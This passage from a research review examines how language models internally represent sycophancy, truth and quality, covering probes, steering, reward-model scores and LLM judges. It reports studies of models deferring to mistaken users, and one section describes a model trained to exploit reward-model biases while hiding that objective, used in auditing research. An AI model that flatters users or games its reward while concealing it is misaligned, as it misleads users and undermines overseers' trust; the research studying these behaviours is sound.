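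Pandey built a third direction by contrasting agreement with disagreement on claims that have no right answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza." Many of the same heads ranked highly, but this direction was nearly at right angles to the one for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine below 0.14. If the opinion direction captures only agreement, this is further evidence that models represent agreement and truth separately. Lu and colleagues, however, found that an axis derived from opinions partly matched one for simple truths, so the overlap may depend heavily on how researchers word the task.

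#### What silencing the heads shows

When Pandey silenced the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on plain true-or-false statements stayed about the same (69% before and 70% after). Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. But the result also weakens the case for a shared mechanism. If the model relied on these heads to judge plain statements, silencing them should have lowered its accuracy there. Perhaps the model has a backup mechanism for plain statements that it doesn't use when a user is involved.

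The effect on sycophancy wasn't consistent across models either. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 points. The model's accuracy on plain statements was 50% both before and after, no better than guessing, so this result can't show whether the model kept its knowledge.

Other interventions support Pandey's claim more clearly. Pandey measured the causal effects of 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B, between heads and from heads to the output, and the effects on the two tasks correlated at 0.993. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream of Gemma-2-27B raised sycophancy from 10.5% to 100%. This makes sense if the direction carries the information that the user is wrong, since the model's disagreement would depend on that information.

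Training can apparently reduce sycophancy without removing this information. Llama-3.3-70B differs from Llama-3.1-70B only in its post-training and is much less sycophantic (3.5% compared with 39%), but the overlap between the lists of heads was similar in both models (51 and 57 of 72). Pandey also trained Mistral-7B to contradict mistaken users, which reduced sycophancy from 28% to 2%. After this training, a probe fitted on the sycophancy prompts worked about as well on plain statements as it had before (AUROC of 0.836 compared with 0.844).

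### Why earlier probes found little overlap

Pandey explains two earlier findings that seem to conflict with a shared mechanism. He attributes the finding by Ying and colleagues to the use of a trained probe, which learns task-specific variation along with the shared signal, whereas a difference of means captures only the shared part. He attributes the finding by Genadi and colleagues to their comparing directions from prompts in different formats, whereas he used identical templates.

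The first explanation has some merit, since task-specific signals can hide a shared one. But a difference of means can have the same problem. In the earlier two-domain example, the direction that failed in the second domain was the difference of means from the first domain. Pandey's own probe doesn't fit the explanation either. It was an ordinary logistic regression on the full residual stream, the kind of probe Pandey blames for the earlier failures, yet it transferred from sycophancy prompts to plain statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth.

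The second explanation, that the formats matched, can't be why Pandey found more overlap. Pandey used the same template for right and wrong answers within each task, but the two tasks had different formats ("Am I correct?" and "Is the following true or false").

A more likely reason is that the studies measured different things.

| | Ying and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | The model drops its own answer for the user's | The user's answer is wrong, whether or not the model accepts it |
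| Where the probe reads | The model's reply | The end of the prompt, before any reply |
| Questions | Multiple-choice science | Trivia with a suggested answer |

Pandey's probe detects when the user is wrong. Its positive cases include ones where the model went on to correct the user, which were the majority in Gemma-2-2B. A probe for sycophantic lying has to detect when the model's own reply defers to the user. A model could easily represent a user's false claim much like any other false statement but represent its own deferential reply differently. Pandey's results therefore don't refute those of Ying and colleagues.

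They also do not show that models know they are wrong when they agree with a wrong answer, which would take evidence from cases where the model did agree. The closest evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, which accepted every wrong answer while its activations still separated wrong answers from right ones well enough for the probe to transfer. But its 50% accuracy on plain statements suggests that it may have said "yes" or "true" to nearly everything in these formats, which would be a response bias rather than deference to the user.

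A better test would be to fit one probe on plain statements and apply it twice to each conversation, once at the user's claim and once at the model's reply. Researchers could then compare conversations in which the model gave in to the user with ones in which it did not, on the same question.

### How the user's opinion reaches the answer

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how a user's opinion affects processing through the network. They used multiple-choice science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user named a wrong option. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion, so that the model's answer changed from, say, D to B only because B now labelled the right answer.

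When researchers converted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B directly into answer probabilities, all four options stayed near chance until layer 16, after which the probability of the user's option rose sharply. To find where the user's opinion took effect, they replaced the activation at the last token with one from the same question without an opinion. The replacement began to restore the right answer from about layer 12. In the control, it had almost no effect before layer 17. So the opinion affects the last token's activation several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

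A small set of early attention heads carried the user's opinion. Probes on their output could identify which option the user had named but were poor at identifying the correct answer. Removing a few of these heads eliminated most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy, although in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B the signal was spread over more heads. Later heads carried whichever answer the model was about to give.

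This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model first finds the right answer and then overrides it. Here the user's opinion comes before the answer and changes which one the model retrieves. In Pandey's task, the model judged the user's answer instead of choosing its own, so each account could be right for its own setting.

Chen and colleagues also object that earlier studies, including Pandey's, rarely separated the heads that carry an opinion from those that output an answer. This could explain some of the overlap Pandey found. Both of Pandey's tasks end just before a verdict ("yes" or "no" in one, "true" or "false" in the other), so heads that help produce verdicts would rank highly in both. Pandey also found that the shared direction in Gemma favours words such as "none" at one end and "yes" and "agreed" at the other, which fits this explanation.

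The early heads were largely the same when the model answered trivia questions in its own words, with eight of the top ten in common. But after the question "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the model's original answer. Genadi and colleagues were therefore probably studying a different mechanism from Pandey, which is another reason not to treat their results as directly conflicting.

### Differences between facts, opinions and models

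Giving in to the user on a fact may also involve a different direction from giving in on an opinion. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared the two in conversations where the user pushed back after the model had corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on an opinion. The study fitted probes to separate replies in which the model gave in from replies in which it held firm.

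| Model | Facts probe on opinions | Opinions probe on facts | Cosine between steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.91 | 0.87 | +0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 | −0.11 |

Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.91 on its own type of sycophancy. The two types share most of their representation in Gemma but little in Llama. Steering Llama with two separate vectors reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined vector. However, these conversations contain no genuine agreement, so the shared direction in Gemma could represent any change of position, including a justified one.

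Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Gemma-2-9B personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Adding the main directions for a persona to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the same directions from a run with the persona had less than 7% of the effect of deleting the whole layer. The directions can produce the behaviour but don't seem necessary for it, so they pass half of the test of use set out at the start of the report.

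That comparison may understate how necessary the directions are, because deleting a whole layer does far more damage than removing a persona would. Jain and colleagues also found that the three personas share a dominant direction. They designed all three to be accommodating, so some overlap was to be expected, and it may not reflect a general feature for pleasing people.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found no usable direction for giving in to the user in two very small models. They challenged right answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B in four ways, and both models switched to a wrong answer just over 40% of the time. They read the activation just before the second answer, compared cases of giving in and holding firm on the same question, and tested each direction only on questions they had not used to fit it. The best AUROCs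 were 0.58 and 0.55, below the 0.70 they had set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. The same method had an AUROC of 1.0 for detecting whether the user had pushed back.

In a pilot with 52 cases, a direction scored 0.81 when tested on its own training data, so relying on that test would have produced a convincing false discovery. The negative result covers only one position in two tiny models, and the signal might exist in individual attention heads or in larger models. Still, the result suggests that much of the near-perfect accuracy elsewhere comes from reading a reply that already agrees with the user.

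The two models also differed in which kind of pressure worked most often. Qwen gave in most often to a plain "Are you sure?" (50%, compared with 38% for an emotional appeal), while Llama gave in most often to the emotional appeal (52% compared with 38%). A direction that worked well in one model might therefore miss much of what makes another give in.

### A "good answer" feature that includes pleasing the user

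These experiments give little sign of a single feature that covers both good answers and pleasing ones. Such a feature should respond to praise, agreement and truth, and steering along it should change all three. But praise had its own direction at every layer, and steering for truth did not stop models from giving in to the user. The early heads that Chen and colleagues found seem to carry the answer that the user named, which is more a fact about the conversation than a judgement of quality. Some features may still be broad. In Gemma, for example, giving in on facts and giving in on opinions appear to share a feature.

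Researchers could also create a mixed direction by accident if they fit a "good answer" direction only on conversations in which the user is right. Every right answer then agrees with the user and every wrong answer disagrees, so in the simple model above the direction is proportional to a + t. Measured from the average activation μ, a sycophantic reply scores |a|² − |t|² along this direction, and an honest correction scores |t|² − |a|². If the two signals are equally strong, both replies get the same score. If the agreement signal is stronger, as the cosine of 0.99 suggests it is in early layers, the sycophantic reply scores higher. Fitting the direction on equal numbers of all four cases would cancel a and leave only t, if the labels come from an answer key rather than from raters who prefer agreement.

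## The quality score inside reward models and AI judges

Answer keys are scarce outside subjects like maths and code, so developers often train assistants on people's preferences instead. They fit a reward model to those preferences so that it can score responses, then train the assistant to raise its score. A standard reward model has a single direction for good responses because its designers built one in. Experiments suggest that this direction adds together several properties, some of which have little to do with being right.

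An ordinary language model can also act as a judge if prompted to rate a response, but it has no built-in quality direction. Such a judge seems to use some of the same internal mechanisms to reach a verdict in different judging tasks, but it also has separate features for different criteria and biases.

### How the reward head works

To build a reward model, developers take a language model and replace its last step, which predicts the next token, with a reward head that outputs one number. If h is the activation at the last token of a response, the score is

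r = w·h + b,

where w is a learned vector and b a constant. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label for the one people preferred. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, give the usual formula for the chance that people prefer response A to response B:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), which makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

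The constant b cancels when you subtract one score from the other, so the head is a linear probe for which of two responses people preferred. Because both responses answer the same prompt, the head can't succeed just by detecting easy questions, as many correctness probes may do.

A single score can still combine several properties. Suppose a user is mistaken and a reward model compares two replies, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. The table shows how the wrong reply's score might differ from the correct one's.

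| Property | Wrong reply's lead when the user is wrong | Wrong reply's lead when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Agreement with the user | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Polish | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Chance of being preferred | 62% | 18% |

In the first case, the model rates the wrong reply higher 62% of the time, even though it gives correctness substantial weight. In the second case, the user is right, so the wrong reply disagrees with them, and the model rates it higher only 18% of the time. Testing the model only on users who were right would make it look good at detecting mistakes.

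### Whether the direction was there before training

Training a reward model usually changes the whole network as well as the head. This can shift the activations to fit the head's direction, so finding a clean quality direction afterwards doesn't show that the original language model had one.

A better test is to freeze the network and train only the head. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) notes that reward models built this way have performed competitively. With the network frozen, a training step on one pair changes w by

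ηg(h⁺ − h⁻), where g = σ(r⁻ − r⁺).

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the preferred and rejected responses, r⁺ and r⁻ are their scores, and η is the step size. The factor g is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong preference. If w starts at zero, g is one half for every pair, so a first step over the whole dataset makes w proportional to the difference of means, which is the average preferred activation minus the average rejected one. Later steps give more weight to the pairs that the reward head still gets wrong.

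However, the frozen network is sometimes already a reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models with several scores whose developers fitted the heads to the activations of an existing reward model. The earlier preference training could have created the directions in such a network.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, avoided this problem by reading the activations of the model that wrote the answers. Their method, SWIFT, joins the activations from all layers at each token into one long vector. One linear formula turns that vector into a score r_t for the token, and another, followed by a logistic function, turns it into a weight g_t between 0 and 1. The answer's score is the weighted average

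R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t.

SWIFT was trained on whether answers were correct, not on human preferences, and then used to choose among several answers to each question. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct when Llama-3.1-8B wrote 64 answers to each question.

| Method of choosing | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | 47.2% | 80.4% |
| Skywork reward model | 53.4% | 89.2% |
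| Eurus reward model, fine-tuned on the same datasets | 50.2% | 91.0% |
| SWIFT | 62.6% | 90.6% |

SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters, compared with about 7 billion for each of these reward models. Its result on MATH is good evidence that an ordinary assistant's activations contain information about which of its answers to a question are right. But Guo and colleagues trained a separate version for each dataset, so the result doesn't show whether there is a general direction. The assistants had also been post-trained, possibly with a reward model.

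Some of a reward model's preferences seem to come from pretraining, though the evidence concerns values more than correctness. Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied ten reward models built on either Llama or Gemma in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the models score possible one-word answers. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, while models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The word probabilities of the original pretrained models showed the same difference.

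They then trained new reward models from both families on identical data. The difference shrank early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even that many did not close the gap between models built on Qwen and those built on the other two.

So part of what a reward model scores highly comes from the text its base model learned to predict, and preference training is unlikely to create the score from scratch. This doesn't show that the base model already had a direction for quality, since word probabilities can differ for many reasons.

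### What the score adds together

The score is linear in the final activation, so researchers can split it into contributions from each layer. A layer's contribution is the projection onto w of what that layer added to the residual stream. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) built a software library that uses this linearity and applied it to two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM.

In Skywork, the score gap between a preferred and a rejected response reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. The last three feed-forward blocks contributed most to the gap (a feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately). But when Nadaf swapped each component's activations between the two responses, swaps in the early and middle layers often changed the score most. In one comparison about helpfulness, swapping the first feed-forward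 block's activations changed the score by 30 points, while swapping those of the late blocks had almost no effect.

Across Skywork's components, the size of a component's contribution and the effect of swapping it had an average rank correlation of −0.26. Projecting onto w evidently shows where the model writes its score but not where it computes it. Nadaf ran the swaps on only one pair of responses for each type of quality, so the exact figures mean little.

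#### One direction or several

Nadaf also compared directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. Training alone would produce some overlap, because it pushes every preferred response towards higher scores along w, whatever the reason people preferred it. The similarities are therefore weaker support for a single quality direction than they first appear.

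Directions for particular styles also had positive cosines with Skywork's reward direction. Agreement had the highest (0.34), above helpfulness (0.29), and hedging had the lowest (0.25). Confidence should be roughly the opposite of hedging, but its cosine was also positive (0.26), whereas one of the two would be negative if the directions were opposites. They probably share something else, such as the difference between a fuller response and a plainer one, which may also contribute to the cosine for agreement.

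Adding these directions to the activations raised the score in proportion to the amount added. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the model represents agreement linearly. However, the size of the effect was 2.8 to 3 times the cosine for all six styles. The formula for the score predicts a nearly constant ratio like this if the directions are added near the final layer, because adding αv to h raises w·h by αw·v. The steering test therefore provides little evidence beyond the cosines.

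Skywork also strongly penalised sycophantic replies in a direct test of only two pairs. A model can reward a generally agreeable style and still penalise blatant flattery.

ArmoRM fits the idea of one direction less well, because it scores a response on 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. Nadaf used the average of the 19 directions as a stand-in for the reward direction, and no style had a cosine above 0.08 with that average. The average may be a poor stand-in, because it doesn't account for the changing weights.

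#### Scores built from named features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues designed a reward model whose score is easier to take apart. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally has one meaning. The score is

r = Σ w_i z_i,

where z_i is the strength of feature i and w_i is its weight. In the version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 192 of 65,536 features can be active at once.

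One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy, but neither responds specifically to correctness. When two answers to the same maths question are compared, the calculation feature might contribute about equally to both scores, or it might favour the answer that looks more technical. Zhang, Shi and colleagues also changed the weights on safety features, which shifted the scores of safety-related responses with little effect on others. If the score depended on a single feature for quality, they could not have adjusted safety separately. The feature descriptions are only approximate, however, because a language model wrote them.

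#### Scoring every possible word

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied which replies reward models score highly, without looking inside the models. They used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply, about 128,000 tokens for Llama models and 256,000 for Gemma.

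The ten models gave clearly different rankings. Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma put words such as "love" and "wonder" at the top, and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and mostly fragments of computer code last. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that these words appear unusually often in the rejected responses in the training data. If so, the models learned to treat a sign of bad responses as bad in itself.

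They also asked for the worst thing ever. Negative words now scored higher than positive ones, so the score depends on whether a word suits the question, not just on how pleasant the word is. But many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both. The score seems to combine how well a reply fits the question with how acceptable it is as a reply to any question.

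Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After Christian, Kirk and colleagues adjusted for how positive the words were, this effect remained in two of the ten models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing ever, five when it asked for the "greatest" and eight when it asked for the "worst". The score may therefore also reflect familiarity, perhaps as a result of pretraining. However, one-word replies are unusual inputs for a reward model, and these biases may matter less in long responses.

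#### Information the score leaves out

A reward model's activations can contain useful information that its score doesn't reflect. Li, Fu and Guo tested this while training assistants. For each prompt, the assistant wrote eight responses and a reward model scored them. The researchers then moved each score towards the scores of responses with similar activations in the reward model. With one common training algorithm, this raised a Qwen assistant's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 36.3% to 42.9%.

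One control moved all eight scores towards their average. This made almost no difference, but that result shows little because the algorithm rescales each group of scores anyway. In two more informative controls, using the assistant's own activations to decide which responses were similar helped less than using the reward model's, and shuffling the reward model's activations among the responses made the assistant worse than ordinary training did. The reward model's activations therefore group responses in a way that is relevant to preferences. This may mean that the score misses some part of quality, or only that averaging over similar responses removes noise.

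### Training a model to please a biased reward model

An assistant trained against a reward model can learn to raise the score without improving its answers. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) lists these known results: sycophancy, excessive length, and answers that are more convincing but no more accurate.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit systematic biases in reward models while concealing that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released an open model of the same kind, with its training data, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), so that others could test methods of finding hidden objectives.

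Models like this, which deliberately exploit a bias, are useful for distinguishing a direction for "what raters will reward" from one for "what is good". In most assistants, the two would be hard to tell apart because both would give high scores to good answers. In these models, they should differ on exactly the responses that show the bias, and a direction that still scored those responses highly would be tracking approval. Jiang and colleagues saw a mild version of this when preference training raised the value score of an arbitrary word.

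### A shared evaluator in language models used as judges

A language model that acts as a judge gives its verdict in words or numbers, and that verdict can depend on the form of the question. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but when asked for a yes-or-no answer, it said they were not similar.

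To find out where such inconsistencies arise, they traced which connections between a model's components affected its verdicts. They used five models and five tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, which of two responses is better, and how positive a review is. For each task, they traced one set of connections for numerical ratings and another for verbal labels. They call the connections shared by both sets the latent evaluator and the rest task formatters.

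In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring a small set of at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating between a good example and a bad one. In Gemma-3-12B, any two tasks shared at least about half of their components. Feldhus and colleagues also found a single direction, in the output of one late attention head, that could move the rating in the lake example from 3 to 4. They conclude that models first compute a continuous judgement and that the inconsistencies arise when the models convert it into a particular format.

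This is evidence for a fairly general judging signal, but not necessarily one for quality. Two sentences can be very similar without either being good, and a sentence is no better for following from another. These tasks share a high or favourable verdict, whatever the prompt asks about. That resembles the component Lu and colleagues found in verdicts on opinions, words and letters.

Feldhus and colleagues also silenced the latent evaluator to see whether the models needed it for anything besides judging. Ratings collapsed, but the models kept more of their knowledge than when the same number of random components were silenced, except for Gemma-3-12B. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of medical questions fell from 78% to 48% without the evaluator, and to about 20% when random components were silenced instead. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 79% to 18% without the evaluator, but only to 56%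 with random components silenced.

The comparison with random components is rather lenient because they came from anywhere else in the network, including early layers, where damage can disrupt everything that follows. A drop of 30 points on medical questions also suggests that the evaluator in Qwen2.5-7B does much besides judging. In the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, silencing the evaluator hardly affected knowledge, but silencing random components hardly affected it either.

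### When activations predict quality better than the verdict

Several studies find that AI judges' activations predict human ratings better than their verdicts do. This would be expected if judges lose information when they put a judgement into words, though the reasons differ between studies.

One reason is that the stated ratings are coarse and erratic. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve judges rate the same responses ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the better response higher in 50.1% of pairs, and equal or higher in 92.6%.

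A simple remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If a judge splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5, the response gets a score of 4.5. On sets of paired responses, this average, or the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the response is good, was up to five percentage points more accurate than the stated ratings. Probes helped most when the output probabilities were unreliable, as in Qwen3 14B. Much of the advantage over stated ratings therefore requires neither access to activations nor information that is missing from the output probabilities. A single internal score would produce the same ties if it were rounded to a whole number.

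#### Adversarial comparisons

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) report a much larger gap in *Opening LLM Judges*, which studied 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is worse. The judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time, even after their results were averaged over both orders of the answers. A probe trained with human labels on the same judges' activations agreed with people 84.6% of the time.

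Most of the probe's success could come from answer length, because always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. To check this, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. On examples balanced for length, the probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts scored 48.2%. So the activations contain information about the better answer that the verdicts don't reflect, but much less than the probe's original accuracy suggests.

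The table shows results for five of their eight benchmarks. The second column shows how well response length alone predicts the human label.

| Benchmark | Predictability from length | Verdict, averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar | 0.80 | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 58.2% | 55.5% |

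The probe helps most where length predicts the label best. Across all eight benchmarks, the probe's gain over the judge's raw verdict had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well length predicted the label. Mukherjee and Sitaram recommend using length's predictive power to decide when to read the activations, since a judge with a length bias will make errors on benchmarks where length predicts the label. But a probe trained on each benchmark's own labels can also learn that benchmark's surface patterns, which would produce the same correlation. On the two benchmarks where length was uninformative, the probe had almost no advantage or did slightly worse. It also had no advantage on two further tasks in which the judge scored one answer at a time against a written standard.

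These probes were trained and tested on the same benchmark, so they don't show that one quality direction works everywhere. They also don't show that a judge uses the information they find, a distinction Mukherjee and Sitaram are careful to make. In separate experiments, they changed the activations of 41 judges and could typically flip the verdict from about 58% of the way through the network, but could read it directly only from about 91%. How early a judge's verdict could be flipped did not predict how much a probe improved on that judge.

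### Separate criteria and separate biases

A judge with one quality direction should use much the same features whether it is asked to rate style or accuracy. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 news summaries that experts had rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with 27 billion parameters, rated the summaries on one criterion at a time.

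The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active more often on summaries the experts rated highly, or on those rated poorly. Each criterion had its own set of 42 to 87 such features. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion, more features marked bad summaries than good ones. For consistency in Gemma, 66 features marked bad summaries and 21 marked good ones. A general quality score in these judges would therefore be closer to a sum of detectors for different flaws than to a single feature for merit.

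They then trained probes on these features to predict the experts' ratings. The table gives the results for Gemma on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Criterion | Gemma's stated rating | Probe on the selected features | Probe on the other active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
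| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The probes usually agreed with the experts more closely than the judge did, except on consistency in Gemma. The gain was largest for fluency, possibly because the judge applied a different standard from the experts. The judge was prompted to look for formatting problems, and all of the summaries were in lower case. A probe trained on the experts' ratings would correct for that difference. The judge's stated ratings were also rounded to whole numbers, which would have made them somewhat less accurate.

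The last column weakens the case for separate features. Features that individually failed the test for any link with quality still predicted the ratings fairly well as a group, so the relevant information is spread across many features. The prompts also differed between criteria, and the fluency prompt left out the article. These differences could have activated different features for reasons unrelated to quality. Summaries of the same article, or by the same system, could also appear in both the training and the test data. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might have learned to recognise the article or system instead of detecting quality.

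Still, a single direction doesn't easily explain why the probe for consistency in Qwen scored 0.69 with the features for consistency alone but 0.62 with the combined features for all four criteria. This is weak evidence for criterion-specific signals, since extra inputs can also lower a probe's accuracy by causing it to overfit the training data.

#### Directions for bias

Judges also respond to things that should not affect their scores. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added seven kinds of misleading cue to answers without changing their content. For example, they labelled an answer as coming from GPT-4 or from the much older GPT-2, or added a note that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful.

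The direction for each kind of bias came from comparing a judge's activations with and without the biasing cue, using cases where the cue had changed the score by at least two points out of ten. The directions differed between kinds of bias and became clearer in later layers. Adding a bias direction to the activations for an answer without the cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue restored the original score. Random directions of the same length had about a tenth of the effect.

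Xu, Li and colleagues conclude that these directions are not simply a readout of the score. They tested for this because the directions come from cases where the score moved, so they might just mean "give a lower score". The test used the direction for one bias on examples of another. If they are right, several distinct directions feed into one rating, much as correctness, agreement and polish do in the worked example.

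The bias directions also carried over to new subjects. A linear classifier trained on the judges' projections onto these directions for six benchmarks predicted whether a cue would lower the score on three others. Its AUROC was 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a method that used only the text. The three new benchmarks contained the same kinds of cue, so this result doesn't show that the directions carry over to new biases. Similarly, when Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off the internal pathways for known biases, the bias fell by about half on data they had not used to find those pathways.

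## Whether steering along a correctness direction improves answers elsewhere

If a model's activations show that its answer is wrong, shifting them along the direction associated with correct answers might fix it. Researchers have tried this with factual questions, maths and code, and some report large gains on the kind of task they used to find the direction. Some gains also carry over to similar tasks, but none of these experiments shows that steering along one direction improves answers to problems that need clearly different kinds of reasoning.

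### What each intervention can show

Under the test of use set out at the start of the report, adding a general correctness direction should be enough to raise accuracy on a new task, and removing it should lower accuracy. Adding a random direction of the same length should not change accuracy. If it raises accuracy as much, the gain is not specific to the correctness direction.

Subtracting the direction is a fairly weak test of whether it represents correctness. Many more changes to a model's activations would spoil an answer than fix one, so accuracy may drop only because the subtraction disrupted other processing the model needs.

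The choice of new task matters as much as the controls. The new task can differ from the original in subject (chemistry instead of history), format (written answers instead of multiple choice) or kind of reasoning (a long calculation instead of recall). Only a change in the kind of reasoning is a demanding test, because a direction that helps a model recall facts may well do so in any subject or format.

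### Why a surer model is not a more accurate one

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. Doubling the gap between their log-probabilities raises the first to 69%, but the same answer is still the more probable one, whether or not it is right.

A fixed direction also has trouble favouring the right answer, because the right answer changes from question to question. Let u_A and u_B be the vectors that turn the final activation into scores for answers A and B. Adding αv to that activation changes the gap between the scores by

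α(u_A − u_B)·v,

which is the same for every question. If A is right half the time, the push hurts about as often as it helps. Steering at an earlier layer can do better, because later layers can respond differently to different questions. But then it has to work by changing how the model handles the question.

Steering a model to sound more confident can make it less accurate. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models to express less doubt in their working. On problems that three large models already solved at least 97.8% of the time, this shortened their responses by 30% to 35%, while steering along a random direction lengthened them. On hard competition problems, the same steering lowered accuracy at every model size. Ying and colleagues' domain-specific truth directions had a similar limit, since they mainly strengthened answers the model already favoured.

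### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early attempt to steer a model towards the truth. For each attention head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a probe to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions. The best probe was 83.3% accurate. They then chose the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their preferred setting, and added ασθ to each head's output at every token, where θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α sets the strength.

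The main score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by always replying "I have no comment". A second measure is whether the model gives the highest probability to a true answer from a supplied list.

| Direction added to LLaMA-7B | Truthful and informative | Ranks a true answer first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Random | 31.2% | 25.8% |
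| Found without labels (CCS) | 33.4% | 26.2% |
| Probe's own direction | 34.8% | 27.0% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% | 28.8% |

The random direction barely helped, so the gain depends on the direction. But steering changed what the model wrote much more than it changed which answer the model ranked first. The same was true of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, whose main score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1% while its ranking score rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more cautious answers. In Vicuna, another such model, the reported scores imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

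When both methods drew on the same small share of the questions, putting example answers in LLaMA-7B's prompt scored 49.5% and steering the model scored 43.5%.

Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions, without refitting, to three other tests. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. These tests differ from TruthfulQA in subject, but they mostly require the model to recognise a correct fact. MMLU includes some maths, but the overall score doesn't show whether the maths answers improved. The comparison with random directions covered only TruthfulQA.

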